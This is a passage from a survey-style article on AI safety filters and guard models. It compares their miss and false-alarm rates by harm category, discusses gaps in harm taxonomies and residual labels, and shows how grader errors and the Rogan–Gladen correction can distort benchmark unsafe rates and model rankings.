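In Meta's test, Perspective flagged 7% of the responses about weapons, 1.5% of those about drugs and 75% of those about self-harm, though it had no category for any of the three. Only about one in nine of its flags in that comparison was correct, so it also flagged many benign responses. The self-harm rate was probably higher because texts about killing or cutting oneself share a lot of vocabulary with threats.

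Language models used as moderators can make similar mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) includes a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, did not flag it, perhaps because it contains no slur. Two other models flagged a harmless sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents.

A proper test of whether tone causes misses would word the same harmful instructions both politely and abusively and compare the filters' verdicts. None of these comparisons does that, so it is hard to say how many misses are due to tone.

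### OpenAI's filter before and after the new categories

The 2024 experiment is now mostly of historical interest. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly what changed, because it tested both generations of OpenAI's filter on the same texts.

The researchers collected more than 150 safety policies from eight fields, including finance, law and cybersecurity, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. They used language models with weak safety training to write texts that break each rule. For every unsafe text, they generated a safe one on the same topic, so a filter can't succeed just by recognising the topic. They tested 19 filters, and the table gives the sensitivity of seven.

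| Filter | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, older text filter | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, newer filter | 9% | 5% | 47% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 53% | 33% | 80% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 1% | 2% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 66% | 76% |
| WildGuard | 77% | 64% | 86% |

OpenAI's newer filter, which has the two "illicit" categories, is far better on cybersecurity and only slightly better on finance and law. The finance texts cover topics such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering, and the law texts include forged documents and fabricated evidence. Most of these acts are illicit, but OpenAI's definition of "illicit" is about advice and instructions, and many of the test items are statements or requests. OpenAI's examples, such as shoplifting, are also very different from insider trading.

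Azure's filter has no category for financial crime and caught none of it. Bedrock Guardrails, whose current definition of misconduct mentions fraud, caught 53% of it. For customers choosing between the two services, that one category would matter more than any threshold setting.

Llama Guard 4's 61% sensitivity on finance, together with the combined measure of precision and sensitivity that Kang and colleagues report, implies that only about 56% of its flags were correct. If half the texts were safe, random flagging would get 50%. By the same calculation, WildGuard's precision was about 98%. Llama Guard's list of categories includes specialised advice, so it may be flagging financial talk in general, including talk that breaks no rule.

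Across all 19 filters, Kang and colleagues found that misses tended to be more common than false alarms.

### Miss rates in Safety-Flag

Hu combined seven existing test sets into one, taking about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. Hu tested four guard models on six of the seven sets, leaving out the one on everyday moral judgements because these models are not meant for it.

| Filter | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
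|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Six general language models, mean | 18.2% | 32.9% |

ShieldGemma covers four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, which covers 14. Hu concludes that guard models can miss more harmful items when the type of harm is outside their documented coverage.

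Gaps in their taxonomies could plausibly explain what ShieldGemma and Llama Guard missed, but the miss rates alone don't prove it. These two filters also had the fewest false alarms, so part of the difference may be that they flag less often in general. OLMo-2-7B, which was given a general instruction with no list of harms, missed 54% of harmful items across the seven sets and 94% of those from BeaverTails. Evidently a filter can do very badly on BeaverTails without a gap in its taxonomy.

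WildGuard and Aegis also had an advantage, because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the six test sets, the one that shares its name.

### BELLS-O's results by category

In the most detailed recent comparison, Waibl and colleagues tested 24 systems on 1,100 harmful and 300 benign prompts, and 23 systems on 1,000 harmful and 300 benign prompt-response pairs. They repeated nearly all the tests five times and averaged the results. Some of the harmful prompts came from existing suites, including SimpleSafetyTests.

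The best systems caught 93% to 95% of the harmful prompts and 94% to 96% of the harmful responses. Qwen3Guard's 8B version in strict mode was in the top group on both and flagged none of the 300 benign items in either set. Switching it to loose mode reduced detection about as much as a missing category would, to 82% of harmful prompts and 89% of harmful responses.

Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline content, so these figures are probably higher than they would be on real traffic. Even so, several well-known filters did much worse. OpenAI's newer filter caught 74% of harmful prompts, Llama Guard 4 caught 70%, and the 2B version of ShieldGemma caught 18%.

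The table gives the share of harmful prompts that five filters caught in each category, with the mean for all 24 systems. Waibl and colleagues list one of the filters as "Analyze-text". They ran it only once and call its results indicative.

| Category | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | OpenAI | Llama Guard 4 | Analyze-text | ShieldGemma 2B | Mean of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 100% | 88% | 77% | 51% | 58% | 91% |
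| Cyber | 99% | 90% | 86% | 7% | 0% | 86% |
| Harm to minors | 99% | 95% | 87% | 88% | 14% | 91% |
| Harmful manipulation | 93% | 38% | 50% | 26% | 2% | 74% |
| Hate speech | 85% | 76% | 42% | 90% | 3% | 73% |
| Illegal activities | 98% | 84% | 84% | 29% | 31% | 87% |
| Integrity and quality | 88% | 47% | 47% | 21% | 1% | 66% |
| Physical harm | 98% | 95% | 87% | 74% | 52% | 90% |
| Privacy | 93% | 46% | 69% | 13% | 0% | 76% |
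| Self-harm | 91% | 87% | 64% | 90% | 36% | 78% |
| Sexual content | 100% | 68% | 80% | 93% | 4% | 87% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so it could be off by up to about nine percentage points.

OpenAI's filter is weakest on manipulation, privacy, and integrity and quality, and its list has no category for any of these. It also scored only 32% on responses about manipulation. The manipulation category includes scams and phishing, which OpenAI's "illicit" category may partly cover, but also misinformation and emotional abuse. Waibl and colleagues' sample prompt asks how to make people feel inadequate when they are alone. That is nasty but usually legal, so no OpenAI category clearly applies. The filter could therefore do decently on fraud despite its low overall score on manipulation, but the published figures don't report fraud separately.

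The pattern is even clearer for Analyze-text, which caught about 90% of prompts on hate, sexual content and self-harm, but only 7% of those on cyber offences and 13% of those on privacy. A filter with the four traditional categories of hate, sex, violence and self-harm would produce roughly these results.

### Misses in categories the filters do have

Llama Guard 4 has a category for hate but caught only 42% of the hate speech prompts. Most of these prompts are statements rather than requests, such as a claim that wheelchair users are faking. Llama Guard did better on requests for help with something dangerous, while analyze-text did better on the hateful statements. This is some evidence that filters differ in whether they respond to hostile language or harmful requests, though it doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

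ShieldGemma has categories for hate speech and sexually explicit content, but it caught only 3% of the hate speech prompts and 4% of the sexually explicit ones. It did best on CBRN and physical harm, which belong under its "dangerous content" category. ShieldGemma normally checks one guideline at a time, so the test may have used only the guideline for dangerous content. The small model may also be weak in general. In Kang and colleagues' test, it caught only 2% to 3% of unsafe texts from social media, where hate and harassment are common.

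General language models also missed some kinds of harm more often than others. Waibl and colleagues asked them only whether a text was harmful and gave them no categories, so a missing category cannot explain these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 38% of the self-harm prompts but 89% of the responses about self-harm. A plausible reason is that a message from a suicidal user is worrying without being harmful in itself, whereas an answer that states a lethal dose is clearly harmful. GPT-5.2 caught 67% of the self-harm prompts and 64% of the hate speech, compared with 90% overall.

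Llama Guard 4 also improved on self-harm when it judged responses, from 64% to 89%. The response figures are the relevant ones for grading a test suite, and they are much better than the first Llama Guard's 1%.

Waibl and colleagues define a blind spot as a category in which a system's detection rate is at least 20 points below its own overall rate. They found 30, 19 of them in integrity and quality or harmful manipulation. Both categories mix crimes with conduct that is merely dishonest or unkind, so some filters may miss these prompts because their developers never considered them unsafe. ShieldGemma can't have a blind spot under this definition, because its overall detection rate is only 18%.

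### Filters for training data

Developers also filter the web text used to train language models, often with older tools that have narrow aims. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares four such filters with three guard models: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms. The other two are classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The team ran all seven on sentences from the web that mention gender or regional origin.

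All four filters passed 257,210 of the sentences. The guard models each labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of these unsafe, or about 1.5% to 4%. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters covers. Qwen3Guard most often flagged nonviolent illegal acts. One sentence advertising cannabis sweets passed all four filters because it contained no slurs, sexual terms or abuse.

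The filters also seemed to miss text they are meant to catch. MD-Judge flagged 2,948 of the same sentences for toxicity or harmful representation of groups, the harms three of the four filters target.

It would be a mistake to count all 2,948 sentences as harm that the filters missed, because the guard models may be wrong. Two people read 500 sentences, chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed, and would have kept 91.3% of those flagged by a guard model. However, they were deciding whether to remove a text from training data, which is a different question from whether it is harmful, and their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.46).

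The guard models' verdicts also seem to depend partly on vocabulary. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed moderately with the list of sexual terms (kappa of about 0.5), although a word list takes no account of context. All three guard models more often flagged sentences that mention transgender people than sentences that mention cisgender people. For Llama Guard, the rates were 38% and 22%.

### Moderation on Bluesky

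The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions, so outsiders can check what its system misses in live use. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 10.7 million labels the service applied to posts in 2025. Roughly nine in ten were for pornography, other sexual content or nudity.

The authors checked 1,000 labelled posts by hand and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They then read 1,000 random posts and found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had labelled, which puts its sensitivity at 22%.

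Bluesky has labels for rudeness, threats and intolerance, so missing categories are unlikely to explain most of this. Half of the labels for pornography appeared within about seven seconds of the post, while the median delay for "rude" was 8.4 days. Singh and colleagues take the short delays as a sign of automation and the long ones as a sign of human review. If they are right, Bluesky's automatic filters rarely catch some of the harms it has categories for, and those posts mostly wait for a person to review them.

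## Harms that no category names

The crosswalk that Vidgen and colleagues published for SimpleSafetyTests has a sixth row, "None specified", below its five harm areas. This row marks filters whose instructions name no kind of harm. Of the five filters, only the team's own question to GPT-4 has a tick in this row.

### A question with no list of harms

GPT-4 reads a prompt and a response, then answers "Yes" if the response is safe and "No" if it is unsafe. The question put to GPT-4 includes a reminder that a model can answer an unsafe prompt safely by offering help, refusing or explaining the risks. The question doesn't define "safe", list any harms or give any examples.

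This simple method was the most accurate in every harm area and reached 89% overall. One likely reason is that it doesn't use a list of harm categories, which could leave some harms out. The choice of prompts also helped, because they are so plainly harmful that GPT-4 needed no special policy to agree with the annotators on most responses. The reminder about refusals was probably useful too, since several of the other filters often flagged safe replies to harmful prompts.

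GPT-4 may also have been a better model than those behind the other filters. Vidgen and colleagues considered using the same question with Llama 2 and Zephyr-β, two open models, but neither could follow it as written. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of dropping the categories from the benefit of using GPT-4.

### What a filter loses without categories

Without a list of harm categories, the policy is whatever the model learned in training. A developer can't look up whether GPT-4 counts advice on extreme dieting as unsafe, or edit the rule if it seems wrong. A newer model might also answer the same question differently, with nothing in the prompt to explain the change.

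A bare "No" gives no reason either. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, argue that products need categories because they usually have to tell users why they blocked a request. Their NVIDIA paper introduces a set of labelled conversations for training safety filters. The lack of a reason matters less in grading, because every prompt in a test suite already belongs to a harm area. Vidgen and colleagues could therefore report GPT-4's accuracy separately for scams and suicide. But a grader might flag a response about scams because it contains an insult, and the verdict alone wouldn't show that.

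A filter without categories can still have gaps, and they are harder to spot. WildGuard names no categories, and when the NVIDIA team analysed the topics in the data used to build it, they found too little on child sexual abuse and on suicide and self-harm. A filter can also miss harms in some languages. Chua and colleagues tested WildGuard on RabakBench, their Singaporean test. Its F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 79 out of 100 on texts in Singlish, a local English-based creole, but 2 on the same texts in Tamil. The Singlish score was close to the best of the 13 filters.

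### False alarms

GPT-4 flagged all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, but Vidgen and colleagues warn that it might flag any prompt, which the suite can't rule out because it has no harmless ones. When GPT-4 judged responses, it flagged about 290 safe ones and about 580 unsafe ones, so roughly a third of those flags were wrong. But the safe responses were all replies to harmful prompts, so they don't show how the question put to GPT-4 would work on ordinary conversation.

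Later evidence is indirect. In Hu's *Safety-Flag*, the general language models raised far more false alarms on average than the guard models, and at least one of the general models, OLMo-2-7B, was given an instruction that listed no harms. But WildGuard raised fewer false alarms than Aegis 7B, which does have categories, so training may matter more than a list of harms.

Filters with categories also raise many false alarms. Chua and colleagues found that most filters treated the Singlish phrase "jump down MRT track" as a serious sign of self-harm, although people commonly use it to express frustration. None of these tests runs the same model with and without a list of harms, so it is hard to say how much the lack of a list adds to false alarms.

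### Five labels for what is left over

Llama Guard and RabakBench each add to their lists a residual category for harm that fits none of the named categories. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of AEGIS2.0, gave annotators two extra labels, "Other" and "Needs Caution". *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes an image filter with nine categories and a label for "not applicable". Only some of these labels are meant for unnamed harms.

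| Label | What it covers | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning (Llama Guard) | Crimes that fit no other category | 58% of unsafe responses |
| All other misconduct (RabakBench) | Other illegal or socially unacceptable conduct | The largest of six categories |
| Other (AEGIS) | Harm that fits no category | 1% of items with a harm label |
| Needs Caution (AEGIS) | Text that may or may not be harmful | 13% of all items |
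| Not applicable (LlavaGuard) | Images with no safety concern | About 92% of ImageNet, a large photo collection |

"Criminal planning" is a catch-all category, but only for crimes, such as arson, kidnapping and theft. Inan and colleagues put more unsafe responses in it than in the five other categories combined.

Because that share is so large, the more specific categories describe less than half of the harm in the data. Llama Guard still detected criminal planning, which was one of its best categories in Meta's own test. But a developer who sees that the filter missed 10% of criminal planning can't tell whether it missed a few crimes of every kind or nearly all of the fraud.

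RabakBench's category is broader because it includes conduct that may be legal, such as spreading rumours about someone. A text can have this label and others. Chua and colleagues attribute the category's size to how common misconduct is in local online discussion, but having only six categories probably contributes, because most fraud, drug dealing and hacking has to go in this one.

Despite its name, "all other misconduct" doesn't cover everything else. When Chua and colleagues matched other filters' categories to RabakBench's, they left out Llama Guard's categories for privacy, intellectual property, specialised advice and elections. Yet one of their examples of misconduct asks how to record someone secretly. If Llama Guard flagged that question only as a privacy violation, the flag would not count.

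LlavaGuard is instructed to label an image "not applicable" when none of its nine categories applies, and Helff and colleagues always treat such images as safe. A photograph of a stranger's medical records, for example, fits none of the categories, so the filter would probably pass it. Of ImageNet's 1.3 million images, LlavaGuard assigned about 105,000 to a named category and rated about 20,000 unsafe. Most of the images outside the named categories are presumably ordinary photographs of animals and objects. A large "not applicable" share is therefore no cause for alarm, but it can't be used to estimate how many harmful images the categories miss.

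### Harmful but unlisted, or just unclear

Under the annotation instructions in *AEGIS2.0*, annotators choose "Other" for text that is harmful but fits no category. If they can't tell whether the text is harmful, perhaps because the context is missing, they choose "Needs Caution".

In the first AEGIS data, annotators labeled only 132 items "Other". This could mean that the list of categories was nearly complete. It could also mean that annotators stretched the named categories, especially since one of them, criminal planning, was broad and covered almost a quarter of the items with a harm label.

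"Needs Caution" is far more common, with 3,461 items, and anyone who wants a simple verdict has to decide whether it counts as safe or unsafe. *AEGIS* describes two versions of Llama Guard that were trained further on the same data. The defensive version learned to treat these items as unsafe, and the permissive version as safe.

| Test set | Defensive, F1 | Permissive, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 0.85 | 0.76 |
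| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On the AEGIS test set, both versions had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.941. They ranked the texts about equally well, so the gap in F1 comes mainly from where the cutoff between safe and unsafe falls in each version's ranking.

The AEGIS test set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 that need caution. The unsafe share is 53%, or 66% if the items that need caution are counted as unsafe. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) states that evaluations on this data always treat ambiguous items as unsafe, whereas AEGIS2.0 treats them as safe in all its experiments. Two papers that report results on "Aegis data" may therefore use different correct labels for the same items.

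The defensive version scored 100% on SimpleSafetyTests and the permissive version scored 98%. NVIDIA seems to have tested the prompts alone. If so, flagging more prompts could only raise the score, because every prompt in the suite is harmful.

### From "Other" to new categories

Annotators for AEGIS2.0 who chose "Other" also had to specify the harm, either by picking from a list of further harms or by describing it in their own words. The NVIDIA team later sorted these answers into nine new categories, including fraud and deception, malware, manipulation and unauthorised advice. These categories contain few examples, but they record harms that the original list lacked.

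The team then tested whether naming the new categories improved a filter's verdicts. They trained AegisGuard, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, twice on the same texts with the same safe and unsafe labels. One run used the 12 core categories and put all remaining harm under "Other", while the second run added the nine new categories.

Average F1 across four tests rose from 0.787 to 0.803 with the longer list. The biggest gain, from 0.789 to 0.847, was on responses from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse too much. On OpenAI's moderation set, F1 fell from 0.789 to 0.759. The NVIDIA team attributes the improvement to harms such as phishing and malware, which appear in WildGuard's data but not in the core list. The overall gain is small, perhaps because the version with the shorter list had already learned from its "Other" category to treat unlisted harms as unsafe.

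### ProGuard

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, trained a filter to notice when a harm is missing from its list and to propose a name for it. Llama Guard learned to do nearly the opposite. The table compares what three filters learn to answer when given a phishing email whose category is missing from the list.

| Filter | Answer it learns to give |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Safe |
| AegisGuard | Unsafe: other |
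| ProGuard | Unsafe: outside the list, with a suggested name such as "fraud" |

ProGuard is a safety filter for text, images and combinations of the two. Its taxonomy has 11 broad categories and 28 narrower ones, and Yu and colleagues collected about 87,000 examples to train it. Three models chose the category for each harmful example by majority vote. During training, the researchers randomly removed categories from the list in the filter's instructions and shuffled the numbers of the rest.

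They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. An answer in the right format could earn:

- 1 point for a correct verdict on the prompt, and another for a correct verdict on the response if there was one
- 0.5 points for correctly judging whether the harm was on the list
- up to 0.5 points for picking the right category or, if it was missing, for proposing a good name

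The researchers scored each proposed name by using a language model to measure how close the name's meaning was to handwritten synonyms for the missing category. If the closest synonym had a similarity of 0.85, for example, the name earned at least 0.25 points. Names too far from every synonym earned nothing. To check the scoring, experts chose the better name from pairs of proposed names, and they agreed with the automatic score more than 80% of the time in every category.

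In the main test, Yu and colleagues removed half of the categories from each taxonomy and ran the filters on seven test sets. The table gives each model's lowest and highest results on both measures, which run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Detecting that a harm is off the list (F1) | Naming it |
|---|---|---|
| ProGuard 7B | 57–68 | 6–33 |
| ProGuard 3B | 39–55 | 5–33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32–57 | 0–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15–43 | 4–36 |

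ProGuard 7B was the best at detection on all seven sets. The two general models tended to force a harm into one of the remaining categories.

ProGuard's detection scores may be no better than those of a filter that always answers "outside the list." Such a filter would have an F1 of about 67 if about half of the harmful items belonged to removed categories, and ProGuard's scores are around that level or below it. Yu and colleagues don't report precision and sensitivity separately, so it is hard to tell how well ProGuard distinguishes listed harms from unlisted ones.

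The results for naming these harms are weaker still. ProGuard 7B beat Gemini on five of the seven sets, but three of those five used ProGuard's own taxonomy and the synonyms from its training. On the other four sets, each model won two.

The missing categories were also harms, such as weapons and fraud, that other examples in ProGuard's training data had named. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether ProGuard could recognise a new kind of harm. It is closer to the case where a test suite covers fraud but the filter has no category for it. In that case, a reliable answer of "unsafe, but not in any listed category" would be much more useful than "safe".

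The extra task doesn't seem to have made ordinary detection worse. On text prompts, ProGuard 7B had an average F1 of 90, compared with 91 for GPT-4o-mini.

### The case for closed lists

A closed list of categories suits a product whose owner wants to allow something the filter would otherwise flag. For example, a legal advice service might remove the specialised advice category, and it would not want the filter to keep flagging its answers as an unlisted harm.

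Closed lists also let developers weigh each category separately. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that a developer can use Llama Guard 3 for selected harms only. For each category, the developer can compare the violations the filter prevents with the harmless requests it blocks. The question to GPT-4 doesn't allow this because it has no separate categories to switch off.

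Some filters follow changes to their category lists fairly well. Helff and colleagues took images that LlavaGuard's usual policy treats as unsafe and changed the policy to allow the relevant category. Their published scores imply that the 7B version then correctly answered "safe" about 89% of the time. A filter that rarely flags anything would also do well on this test, so they combined the result with ordinary accuracy. On the combined measure, LlavaGuard scored 90 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 77.

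Written rules can make human labels more consistent too. Vidgen and colleagues told their annotators to apply the team's guidelines rather than their own beliefs, which may be one reason the annotators agreed so often. The blunt prompts must also have helped. The rules concerned what makes a response unsafe, not which category it belongs to. Open-ended labels are harder to apply consistently. For example, one of the nine categories that came out of "Other" in AEGIS2.0 is "Immoral/Unethical", and two careful annotators could easily disagree about what belongs there.

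A closed list of categories gives both sides of a disputed verdict a rule to consult, but it doesn't necessarily make the verdict more accurate. The NVIDIA team found that including descriptions of what each category allows and forbids made training take five times as long, with no consistent improvement over listing only the names. They suspect the underlying model had already learned enough about the harms for the names to suffice.

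## What a coverage gap does to a benchmark's score

A filter can miss most unsafe responses and still report an unsafe rate close to the true one, because false alarms fill in for the misses. The reported rate is the sum of the two kinds of flag:

reported unsafe rate = true unsafe rate × sensitivity + safe share × false-alarm rate

### The right total from the wrong responses

In the SimpleSafetyTests experiment, annotators labelled 608 of 3,000 responses unsafe, or 20.3%. OpenAI's filter had a sensitivity of 29% and a specificity of 81%, so its false-alarm rate was 19%:

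0.203 × 0.29 + 0.797 × 0.19 = 0.059 + 0.151 = 0.210

The filter would therefore flag 21.0% of responses, less than a percentage point from the true unsafe rate. But only 5.9 of those 21 points come from unsafe responses, so about 28% of its flags are right.

The table does the same sum for the other filters whose rates Vidgen and colleagues give, and for a grader that calls everything safe.

| Grader | Reported unsafe rate | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy |
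|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 prompt | 29% | 67% | 89% |
| OpenAI's filter | 21% | 28% | 70% |
| Perspective | 15% | 25% | 72% |
| Mistral's prompt | 65% | 24% | 45% |
| Calls everything safe | 0% | No flags | 79.7% |

The best filter in the table, the GPT-4 prompt, overstates the unsafe rate by almost nine points, while the estimate from one of the worst is nearly correct. As the last row shows, a filter's accuracy doesn't reliably predict the size of this error either.

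OpenAI's filter came so close by luck. If its error rates stayed the same, it would report 19% for a model with no unsafe responses and 29% for a model with nothing else, so every possible model would land within the same ten points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two kinds of error cancel at exactly one true rate:

false-alarm rate ÷ (false-alarm rate + miss rate)

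For OpenAI's filter, that is 0.19 ÷ 0.90, or 21%. The 15 models in the experiment happened to have an average unsafe rate close to this, at 20.3%. The filter would overstate the unsafe rate of a safer group of models and understate the rate of a less safe group.

Most current models are much safer than that group, so false alarms now matter more. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) checks a grader on 5,000 decisions, each about one response and one harm category. People had marked only 146 of these (2.9%) as harmful. The grader missed 76 of the 146 and raised 233 false alarms, so it flagged 303 in total (6.1%), about twice the true rate. The wording of safe texts, such as refusals or crisis support, triggered 143 of the false alarms.

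MLCommons has the same problem on a larger scale with jailbreaks, which make responses harder to judge. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), its evaluator marks 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as hazardous. At those rates, a system that gave only safe responses would have a reported unsafe rate of about 38%. MLCommons warns against reading the absolute rates as precise, and grades each system by comparison with a fixed reference. This works to the extent that the evaluator makes the same mistakes on both systems.

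### How rankings reverse

A filter with a coverage gap makes different mistakes on different models, because models fail on different harms. For example, three hypothetical models each answer the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests. The filter catches 4% of unsafe scam responses, as OpenAI's filter did. Its other two rates are assumptions: it catches 70% of unsafe child abuse responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses in every category.

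| Model | Truly unsafe responses | Correct flags expected | False alarms expected | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, all on scams | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.8% |
| B | 20, all on child abuse | 14.0 | 4.0 | 18.0% |
| C | 10, all on child abuse | 7.0 | 4.5 | 11.5% |

A and B are equally unsafe, but B looks almost four times worse. C gives half as many unsafe responses as A and still ranks below it. A model that refused everything would get 5.0%, slightly worse than A's score, because the filter flags unsafe scam responses less often than it flags safe responses. Every scam A helps with therefore improves its score a little.

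The same reversal could occur with the human labels for real models. Without the instruction to be careful, 50% of Wizard-Mega's responses were unsafe, against 37% of Flan-T5's. Wizard-Mega did especially badly on scams and physical harm. In child abuse and suicide, the two areas where OpenAI's filter caught most unsafe responses, Wizard-Mega gave 12 unsafe responses and Flan-T5 gave 16. If someone counted only the unsafe responses that such a filter can detect, Flan-T5 would appear less safe.

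Similar totals from several filters do not rule this out. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five open models harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles to draw on, and had three filters judge every response. Llama Guard 3 flagged 14% of them, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. The results for individual harms are much further apart:

| Harm | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
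|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Explosives | 25.0% | 33.8% | 24.0% |

ShieldGemma, which has no category for fraud, flagged about one in 400 fraud responses, but it flagged enough additional weapons responses to offset this. People did not label these responses for safety, so the higher figures for weapons could reflect better detection or more false alarms.

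Indira Saravanan and Fraser count a response as unsafe when at least two of the three filters flag it. This is a sensible way to reduce random errors, but it doesn't remove the coverage gap. Since ShieldGemma almost never flags fraud, a fraud response counts only if both of the other filters flag it, while an explosives response counts if any two of the three flag it.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

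If the filter's error rates are known, it seems natural to work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem when a survey uses them to estimate how common a disease is. The derivation takes two lines:

reported = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

reported = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

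Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (reported + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe items equally often.

The correction works well with a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether two items from reviews of scientific papers are similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, so J was 0.84. Dividing by 0.84 makes the sampling error only about 1.2 times larger.

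For OpenAI's filter on SimpleSafetyTests, J is 0.29 + 0.81 − 1, or 0.10. With the reported 21.03%, the formula gives (0.2103 + 0.81 − 1) ÷ 0.10, or 20.3%. It had to return the right answer because the error rates come from the same 3,000 responses, so the match is not evidence that the formula works.

This correction would be close to useless on a new model. With 100 responses and a reported rate of 21%, the sampling error is about ±8 percentage points at the 95% level, and dividing by 0.10 increases it to about ±80 points. Rounding the filter's specificity to 81% also matters, because the corrected rate would be 16% if the specificity were really 80.5% and 24% if it were 81.5%.

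More human labels would help, but the number needed is impractically large. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity needs roughly 200 human-labelled examples for an interval ten points wide, even with unlimited responses to judge. By their formula, OpenAI's filter would need about 33,000, split evenly between safe and unsafe examples. Labelling 250 of the new model's responses by hand would give an interval of the same width without using a filter.

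The formula can also return impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a test of systems that recommend products and films, applies it to a judge whose specificity on one catalogue was estimated from three labels. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also states the formula's basic requirement that the judge flag true failures at a higher rate than other responses. In the invented example, the filter doesn't meet this requirement on scams because it flags 4% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones. J is then −0.01, and the correction multiplies any error by a hundred.

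### One sensitivity for each harm area and model

The 29% for OpenAI's filter is an average over very different harms, so it depends on the mix of unsafe responses in that experiment. About 39% of those responses were in the child abuse and suicide categories, where the filter did fairly well. For a model that fails only on scams, the figure would be 4%.

Using the average makes matters worse. Models A and B from the earlier table together have 40 unsafe responses, of which the filter is expected to catch 14.8, or 37%. With the 5% false-alarm rate, J is 0.32. Correcting both models with these pooled figures gives:

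| Model | True unsafe rate | Reported | Corrected with pooled figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4.8% | −0.6% |
| B | 20% | 18.0% | 40.6% |

A gap of 13 points between two equally unsafe models has grown to 41.

False-alarm rates also vary between areas. OpenAI's filter classified only 38% of responses correctly in its worst area, so it must have flagged more than half of the safe ones there. In other areas it flagged almost nothing. Llama Guard passed nearly everything about suicide. Its J in that area was 0.01, and it would give an unsafe rate of about 0.2% when the true rate was 18%.

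Measuring each area separately doesn't make the correction work where the filter has a gap, because J is close to zero there. But it does show which areas the filter can't grade, so people can label the responses in those areas instead. In SimpleSafetyTests, that means labeling 20 responses per area for each model.

A judge's error rates on the same harm can also differ between models, so a comparison can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two systems that each respond unsafely half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge labels 46% of the first system's responses unsafe and 60% of the second's. These figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30%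 for the second.

They also cite a real case in which researchers testing jailbreaks on Claude 2.1 found that both of their judges often mistook the model's unusual way of responding safely for a harmful answer. This rarely happened with other models.

The correction can badly distort a comparison between models when it assumes equal error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had an AI judge mark two models' answers to biology exam questions. J was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The test used right-or-wrong questions, but the same arithmetic applies to safety tests.

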